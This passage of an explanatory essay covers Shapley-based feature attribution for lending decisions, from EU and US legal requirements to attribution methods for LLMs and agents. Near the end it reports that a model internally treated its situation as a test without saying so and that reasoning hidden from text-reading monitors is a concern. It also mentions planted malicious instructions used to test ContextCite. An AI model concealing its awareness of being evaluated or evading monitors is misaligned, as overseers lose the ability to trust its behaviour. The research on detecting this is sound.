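up to logarithmic factors. Here γ is the share of exceptions that the auditor tolerates within a region, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the two margins of error. The method splits the sample in half and uses one half to test the explanations that the other half received.

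The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data that lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. An explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data. With 20 features, that limit is about one point in 1.2 billion, so no realistic number of applicants would be enough to check the explanation.

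The spheres are an artificial example, and explanations of lending decisions are probably easier to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors, a method that looks for rules that cover broad regions, can give checkable explanations for tabular data with few features. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model's decisions and still mislead people.

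Their results don't cover Shapley values, which are harder for outsiders to check because they come with neither a rule nor a region. An applicant who receives attributions of −50 and −70 learns nothing about what should have happened to anyone else. In the cases where Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values are uninformative, the applicant can't detect false attributions from other customers' scores either. The applicant could check that the attributions add up to the gap between the two scores, but −20 and −100 would also pass.

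An auditor who can choose which inputs to submit is in a better position. *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations can reduce the number of queries such an auditor needs, though the reduction varies greatly between methods. The worst-case results were pessimistic, but in the experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries. The paper leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so these savings depend on an honest provider.

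### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that it is hard to rely on a lender to explain a refusal honestly. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the people who produce and use an explanation both want to find out how the model works. But a refused applicant may want to use the explanation to challenge the lender, so the lender has a reason to prefer one that is hard to challenge. Several research groups have shown that providers can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

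Bordt and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than dishonesty. They argue that a complicated model's decision, unlike the events a witness describes in court, generally has no unique true reason behind it. In their example, four explanation methods, including two versions of SHAP, gave clearly different results for the same person in a census dataset and the same tree ensemble with 12 features. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large attribution, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth. A lender could choose whichever explanation suited it without stating anything false.

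Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are "pointless or even harmful" when interests conflict. They argue that an examiner with enough access to test an explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly. This argument is persuasive when a lender can choose its explanation method after seeing the results. It is less persuasive if a regulator fixes the method, settings and comparison data in advance, although the lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues suggest that a society unwilling to give lenders any such discretion should require models that people can understand directly.

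Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving a third-party auditor more access to the model, which would let the auditor recompute the attributions. If the lender wants to keep the model secret, a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could in principle show that a particular model produced a particular explanation. That would support premises 5 and 6, which concern the computation and the system in use, but not premise 4, because a correctly computed attribution can still fail to answer the applicant's question.

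### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Freiesleben and colleagues point out that, in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover credit scoring.

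In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in case C-203/22 what the information must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had judged her unable to afford even €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

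The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

Attributions are short enough to meet the requirement to be concise. But because of the word "actually", the law also requires premise 6 to hold. Attributions for an outdated model, or for a score that played no part in the refusal, would not describe the procedure the lender applied.

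The Austrian court had asked whether the customer must also learn how each input influenced her rating, which is close to asking for attributions. The Court of Justice didn't include this in its answer, but said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the hypothetical applicant, the lender could say that a debt of 15 instead of 20 would have brought approval. The attributions of −50 and −70 don't contain that information, so a lender that sends only attributions leaves out the kind of explanation the Court suggested might be enough.

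The judgment gives applicants few ways to check what they receive. An expert for the Austrian court had wanted the customer to see the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. The Court of Justice did not require any of these. But a company that claims its model is a trade secret must disclose the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An authority with this access could run checks that applicants can't.

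The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), its new consumer credit law, goes further for loans. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a member of staff makes the final decision. Consumers can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes three rights:

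- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision
- a chance to give their own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

Attributions could form part of the explanation of the logic. They don't describe the risks, such as how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. If they explain only the score, they don't describe the effects on the decision either, because the decision also depends on the cut-off and any business rules.

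The directive also forbids lenders from using special categories of data, such as ethnic origin and health, when they assess creditworthiness. A lender that obeys this rule will report a marginal attribution of zero for ethnic origin. As with the district in the example, the attribution can be zero even when one ethnic group is at a large disadvantage.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people whom a decision seriously affects, when the decision involves credit scoring or another use that the Act classifies as high-risk. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An attribution doesn't describe the system's role, so a lender also has to say, for example, whether staff can overrule the score and how often they do. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already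 provide it, so it may add little for consumer loans. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems like these, to December 2027 at the latest.

### Reasons for credit denial in the United States

US lenders were giving reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

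The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

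This gives lenders a good argument for Shapley-based reasons. In a traditional scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts its own points, so the shortfall on each factor equals its marginal Shapley value, with the comparison group as the baseline. Shapley values extend this accepted practice to models with interactions, and agree with it when there are none. They also divide the whole shortfall among the factors, so the lender can't leave a large part of it unexplained.

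Cheon and colleagues found that often none of the top SHAP features could reverse the decision on its own. Lenders can answer this too, because Regulation B requires reasons for a refusal, and a factor can be a real reason even if changing it wouldn't be enough for approval. This fairly defends using the lists to comply with the rule, but not presenting them as advice.

Neither argument says which comparison group to use, and the choice can change the main reason. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has just passed, with an income of 36 and a debt of 18. With the applicant's income instead, that customer's score would fall from 600 to 528. With the applicant's debt instead, it would fall to 532. Either change triggers the 60-point penalty, because it leaves debt above half of income:

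| Compared with | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical customer (40, 10) | 640 | −50 | −70 | Debt |
| Customer who just passed (36, 18) | 600 | −42 | −38 | Income |

Comparing the applicant with the customer who barely passed resembles the commentary's first method, and comparing them with the typical customer resembles the second. With only two features, the lender would give both reasons anyway, but with 50 features and room for about four reasons, the comparison group could determine which reasons the applicant sees. The axioms hold in both rows, so they can't determine which group to use, and a lender that relies on them should choose the group before it starts refusing people.

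### US guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors also care whether lenders understand their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. It should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine-learning models, such as those for credit scoring, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

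The guidance describes sound practice and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. A vendor would therefore be wrong to advertise that this guidance requires attributions.

It mentions "interpretability measures" in its discussion of conceptual soundness, which means whether a model's design makes sense. For some models, it says such measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. It doesn't recommend SHAP or any other method. Attributions can help assess conceptual soundness. For example, they would probably alert a reviewer if a credit model gave most of its weight to the last digit of a phone number.

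The guidance treats outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what later happened, as a separate part of validation. Attributions for predictions can't replace it, because they can miss concept drift. The guidance also warns that even a sound model can create high risk if people misuse it. Attributions can also be misused, as when someone reads a correct attribution of −50 to income to mean that a higher income would add 50 points.

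### Evidence that can overturn a decision

The Court of Justice said that the main purpose of the GDPR's right to information is to let people express their views and contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender, by its own standards, that it was wrong to refuse someone.

They argue that common explanations can show only that the model has made an error somewhere near the applicant. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that an almost identical person would get the loan. If two people this similar should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves the applicant's chances. This may expose a flaw in the model's estimates, but the applicant might still be a bad risk.

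Their theorems cover counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, but not SHAP. They expect a version of Shapley values based on counterfactuals to do worse, because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's. This fits the impossibility theorems, under which SHAP may not show even whether the model's output rises or falls when a feature of an input increases slightly.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

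**Incorrect data.** Suppose the lender has recorded a debt of 20, but the applicant repaid part of it and owes only 15. With the correct figure, the score is 600 and the lender's model approves the loan. To find such errors, applicants need to see the data the lender used and be able to run the model on corrected values. Attributions suggest which records to check first. For example, an attribution of −70 for debt is a good reason to check the debt record. An error in a feature with a small attribution could still matter, so the applicant should see the other records too.

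A lender could train many equally good models by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. If 70 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, one group is wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure. It is a reason to review the case, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since the majority may be right.

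The applicant might have evidence that the model ignores, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more information into account can't make the best possible decisions less accurate on average. In practice the lender has no model that includes the contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three, which is a broad reading of the law. This reading is strongest for incorrect data, because the GDPR separately gives people the right to access their personal data and have errors corrected. The judgment in C-203/22 doesn't establish a right to run the model or to learn how many other models would have produced the same decision.

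Counterfactual explanations also have limits as a basis for challenging a decision, even though the Court suggested that something similar could be sufficient. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that they are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. The applicant who owes 15 might hear only that an income of 40 would have led to approval, which is true but doesn't reveal the mistake in the debt record. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves, so this applicant could enter the correct debt and see the result.

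Stewart proposes a similar right, based on a survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. In Stewart's example, a lender tells an applicant that she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. She now has an explanation, but she can't verify it or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The survey recorded whether the people who challenged a decision had obtained evidence about how the system behaved:

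| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, the success rate was 93% with evidence and 9% without it. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases people choose to bring, and doesn't claim that evidence caused it. One researcher classified all the cases, and only 11 of those without evidence had been resolved. Even with full access, six cases against online platforms failed because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The survey better supports the modest point that a legal challenge needs testable facts, which an attribution alone rarely provides.

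### A checklist for reporting attributions

If a lender does use attributions in an audit or a letter to an applicant, it should say how it obtained them. The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey is a good starting point. They offer it as a proposal to researchers and reviewers, not as an agreed standard, and illustrate it with a model that predicts loan defaults:

| | What to report | Entry in the credit example |
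|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | Tree ensemble; probability of default for one record |
| 2 | What counts as a feature | 14 columns of data |
| 3 | The baseline | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| 4 | The value function | Marginal |
| 5 | The path or the treatment of coalitions | TreeSHAP's exact algorithm |
| 6 | The axioms that hold and those that fail | Shapley's axioms and consistency hold |
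| 7 | Approximation error and random seeds | Exact, with no sampling error |
| 8 | A sanity check | Attributions change when the model is randomised |
| 9 | A measure of accuracy or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The first five items would resolve many of the ambiguities in the loan example, including whether income gets −50 or −25. The tenth requires the lender to disclose a weakness that a reader might otherwise miss.

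This short example shows that a completed checklist still needs critical reading. The seventh entry is true only for the 1,000 chosen rows, and it should also include how much the attributions vary between samples of that size. For the ninth item, Sarpong and Commey ask for one measure of accuracy and one of stability in their full instructions, but the example gives only the accuracy measure.

The infidelity score is also hard to judge. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change when random noise is added to the input. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so if the output is a probability, the attributions typically mispredict the change by about 11 percentage points. An error of that size could matter a great deal to a borrower near the cut-off, and the checklist doesn't say what score would be acceptable.

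Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to decide whether an attribution suits the user's question, but their ten-item checklist has no entry for that question. A lender could complete every item without telling a refused applicant what would have led to approval. For legal explanations, the checklist needs an eleventh item for the user's question and the test the lender used to answer it. In this applicant's case, the lender could write that it ran the deployed system with a debt of 15 instead of 20 and the system approved the loan.

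## Attribution for large language models

A lender could also paste an application into the prompt of a large language model (LLM), which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The input might be a payslip, a bank statement and a letter instead of two numbers. Shapley's theorem still requires a fixed game, so someone has to choose the players, what removing a player means, and which number represents the model's answer.

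### Turning text into a game

The players can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. As with one-hot columns, splitting one player into several can change the total credit it receives. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the players are documents retrieved by a search tool, and the method uses about ten model calls per document. Ten documents take about 100 calls, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination. The method assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic because documents about one question tend to overlap. If two documents contain the same decisive fact, they split the credit, as duplicated features do.

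Deleting a word can leave a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, as when "never" is removed from "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Many other coalitions, such as "Her never to", aren't grammatical English. *SPEX* replaces missing words with a mask marker, which at least shows that something is missing, but a model that never met such markers in training may respond to them unpredictably. Deleting "never", masking it and replacing it with another word such as "often" each define a different game.

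*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out that the value function has to ignore the order of the sentences in a coalition, but an LLM's answer can change when its input is rearranged. Keeping the remaining sentences in their original order solves this, because each coalition then corresponds to one prompt.

The last choice is which number to attribute to the parts of the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) keeps the model's original answer fixed and measures its probability when part of the context is removed. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) has the model write a new answer to each shortened prompt and measures that answer's similarity to the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does the same with a different similarity measure.

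| Method | Players | Removal | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or longer pieces of the prompt | Deletion | Similarity of the answers' word counts, with more weight on rare words |
| llmSHAP | Any chosen pieces, such as symptoms | Deletion | Similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning |
| ContextCite | Usually sentences | Deletion | Log-odds of the original answer |
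| SPEX | Words, sentences or parts of an image | Masking | Score of one class, or how well the model predicts its original answer |

Both measures can mislead. The probability of a fixed answer falls if the model would now express the same decision in other words, while similarity can stay high even when the decision changes. For example, "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" have a similarity of 0.77 when computed from word counts, where 1 means identical.

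### Random answers and completeness

LLMs usually choose each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a lender's assistant always refuses a loan when given both an income document and a debt document, never when given neither, and half the time when given only one. Let v be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

The Shapley calculation uses the income-only coalition twice, adding v(income) in income's attribution and subtracting it in debt's. The two terms normally cancel, which is why the attributions add up. If the software queries the model separately for each use, the model might approve when v(income) is added and refuse when it is subtracted. If the same happens with v(debt), each document gets an attribution of 1, and the sum is 2 instead of 1. The sum is correct on average, but exactly right in only three runs out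 of eight.

Software can instead store one answer per coalition and reuse it. The sum is then always 1, but income gets all the credit in a quarter of runs and debt gets it all in another quarter. The Shapley values of the average game are 1/2 for each feature. Storing the answers therefore restores completeness only for one random draw of the game, and the next draw may be different.

Naudot and colleagues work out which axioms hold under four procedures:

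| Procedure | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula, one stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula within a sliding window of neighbouring features | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

Naudot and colleagues describe the properties in the last two columns as "if observed, then guaranteed", meaning that they apply only to the answers the software happens to receive. Suppose the assistant refuses half of all applications at random, whatever the applicant's letter contains. If it approves without the letter and refuses with it, the letter gets an attribution of 1, even with stored answers. The letter isn't a null player in the game built from those answers, although it has no effect on the model's probabilities.

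Storing the average of many answers for each coalition works better. With 100 answers per coalition, the letter's attribution would typically be within about 0.07 of zero, and completeness would still hold. Reading the probability of a fixed answer directly, as ContextCite does, avoids the random draws. Making the model always choose the most probable token removes most of the randomness, but the attributions then apply to a setting that the lender may not use.

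Naudot and colleagues tested the procedures by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from four to ten symptoms. Attributions from stored answers were closest to those from new answers, but the latter were themselves random, so we can't tell from this test which procedure comes closer to the average game. The sliding window was much faster because it evaluates fewer coalitions, at most 64 instead of 1,024 for ten symptoms and a window of three. However, if an answer needs three symptoms together and the window covers only two, each symptom gets 1/2 and the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

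### Methods for long inputs

A context of 100 sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, so methods for long inputs sample a few of them and usually assume something about how the model behaves.

TokenSHAP runs the model on every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other subsets of the tokens. A token's score is the responses' average similarity to the original response when the token is included, minus the average when it is left out. If the sample contained every subset, this score would be the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value. The method then rescales the scores, so Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them.

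Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when a language model rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so much of the 0.033 could be noise.

ContextCite fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the original answer from which sentences of the context are present. It deletes a random selection of sentences, records the log-odds, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then fits the formula with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. This needs few model calls if only a handful of sentences matter and their effects roughly add up. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Because the LASSO can set a sentence's score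 to zero, a zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small open models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest usually reduced the probability of the original answer more than deleting those chosen by simpler methods, such as ranking by the model's attention weights. They also planted malicious instructions in the context. ContextCite ranked these first more than 95% of the time, which is strong evidence because the researchers knew what had caused the answers.

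A high score means that a sentence led to the answer, even if the sentence doesn't support it. If a model refuses a loan because it misreads a debt of £2,000 as £20,000, the sentence about the debt should score highly, although it contradicts the model's reasoning.

A linear formula can't represent an interaction like "never fails". In an idealised version, the review scores +1 if both words are present or both are masked, and −1 if only one is masked. Each word's Shapley value is then 0, so the additive formula predicts +1 for all four combinations and is wrong about the two in which only one word is masked. It still satisfies completeness, which constrains the formula only when every feature is present or every feature is absent. Kang and colleagues measure such prediction errors with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average.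 R² is −1 in this example, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP's R² was also below 0 in the earlier tests of SPEX.

SPEX scores groups of words as well as single words. It writes v as a sum of terms, one for each possible group, and the sign of a term depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are masked. The idealised "never fails" example needs only one term. SPEX assumes that very few of the 2ⁿ terms are large. It chooses the masks so that each large term leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, then uses an error-correcting code (a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions) to identify the term's group. It can handle about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

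On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features one at a time. Kang and colleagues also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. People have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This is encouraging, but the model may have used sentences other than the marked ones. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotations are a plain list, whereas SPEX reports interactions, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

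SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many because it also assumes that when a large group of features interacts, smaller groups within it do too. Butler and colleagues tested this assumption on 20 examples from each of two tasks. When they removed one feature from a strong interaction, the remaining group was also among the strongest interactions more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

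Both assumptions can fail. In the idealised "never fails", neither word has any effect alone, so splitting on either word first does not improve a tree's fit. Real double negatives are probably less balanced. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the more basic assumption, finding that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero.

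### Additive explanations of transformers

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages. Leemann and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, a transformer can't compute a sum of separate contributions from its tokens.

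The proof uses repeated words. Attention weights always sum to 1, so averaging five copies of "perfect" gives the same result as averaging one, whereas an additive model's output would have to change with each copy. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in real models. Leemann and colleagues argue that even with these embeddings, networks of a reasonable size couldn't undo the averaging. When they trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on data with an additive relationship, the models' outputs barely changed as the number of copies of "perfect" increased.

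This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which doesn't assume that the model is additive. Suppose an empty review scores 0, while "perfect" and "perfect perfect" both score 2. Each copy in the longer review has a Shapley value of 1, so the values sum to 2, but deleting one copy leaves the score unchanged. The objection concerns premise 4, because it shows that users can't rely on the attributions to predict the effect of deleting words.

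Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores, a value v and an importance s:

output = Σ vᵢ × exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with both sums over all tokens in the text.

Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and "the" has a value of 0.4, and exp(s) is 3 for "great" and 1 for "the". Their weighted average is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0.4)/4 = 1.6. Deleting "the" raises the output to 2, even though "the" alone gives a positive output of 0.4, so no single number for "the" could describe both effects.

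In tests that removed up to ten random words from reviews, SLALOM predicted the model's outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But SHAP matched SLALOM's best average result in a test of which words to delete first. An additive explanation can therefore rank words well even when it predicts outputs badly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's linear formulas often predicted the effect of deleting sentences accurately, which also suggests that additive explanations are sometimes good enough. This is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible sequence of tokens, while ContextCite approximates the model only for parts of one context. In Butler and colleagues' tests, however, the linear formula soon stopped improving with more model calls, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. A user can check whether a linear formula is accurate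 enough for a particular text by measuring its R² on new random deletions from that text.

*Shapley in Context* (2026) defends single-baseline Shapley values for language models that read financial text. It proves that these values satisfy axioms based on financial knowledge, which allow users to compare feature importance within and across models. The comparisons don't require the model to be additive, but they depend on the baseline.

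### Agents that take many steps

An LLM agent works through a series of steps, such as searching a database, reading the result and sending an email. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides an agent's history into components, each a single observation or action, that can serve as features. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides annotated histories for comparing how well different methods rank these components.

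Rerunning an agent from an earlier step also reruns every later step. Suppose an agent greets an applicant, looks up their debt and decides. The lookup finds the wrong record 20% of the time, and this time the error led to a refusal. Rerunning the agent from the lookup changes the decision 80% of the time, and so does rerunning it from the greeting, because the lookup happens again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that the size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. In this case, rerunning only the final decision changes nothing, which points to the lookup.

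*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values for failures that need two mistakes. If one mistake stays in place while the agent redoes the other step, each mistake looks fully responsible, and the effects sum to about 2. If the agent redoes both steps, each mistake looks irrelevant. The Shapley value gives each mistake 1/2. Unlike llmSHAP's stored-answer procedure, the method doesn't reuse coalition values, because reuse would hide how much the results vary between runs. Storing an average for each coalition and reporting the spread would address the concerns behind both choices.

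Sometimes it is unclear how to define the game. *SkillShapley* (2026) treats the steps in an agent's written instructions as players. It can compute exact values only for instructions with few steps, and it works best when the set of steps is fixed. If removing step 2 makes the agent take a different route with more steps, the coalitions are no longer drawn from the same set of players. Removing a step can also make the whole task fail. A large attribution then shows that later steps depend on the removed step, but not that it was especially useful.

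### Hosted models and developers' own monitors

Most people use LLMs through a company's servers and can't see the network's internals, so they can't compute Integrated Gradients unless the provider supplies gradients. TokenSHAP and llmSHAP need only the model's answers, while ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which a provider may not disclose.

Kang and colleagues studied the score that GPT-4o mini, a hosted model, gave to one possible answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, which left no reason to pull the lever. The model still answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to both occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX identified a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the original problem.

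If a provider adds hidden instructions to every prompt, the user can't remove them, so they are present in every coalition, including the empty one. They therefore get no attribution, even if they determine the answer.

Developers can inspect their own models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it works. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says this makes it more urgent for Anthropic, which develops Claude, to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

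*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activations into words. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. No axiom guarantees that the descriptions are true, and the training doesn't explicitly reward truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

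Some of these newer tools still use attribution methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers and uses layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation fails implementation invariance, but the failure matters less here because someone studying a network's internals may want different explanations for two networks that reach the same answer in different ways.

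Lindsey also notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing which "contextual factors" drove a model's decisions. These factors are part of the input, so a developer can test a suspected one by removing it from the context and rerunning the model, many times if its answers are random.
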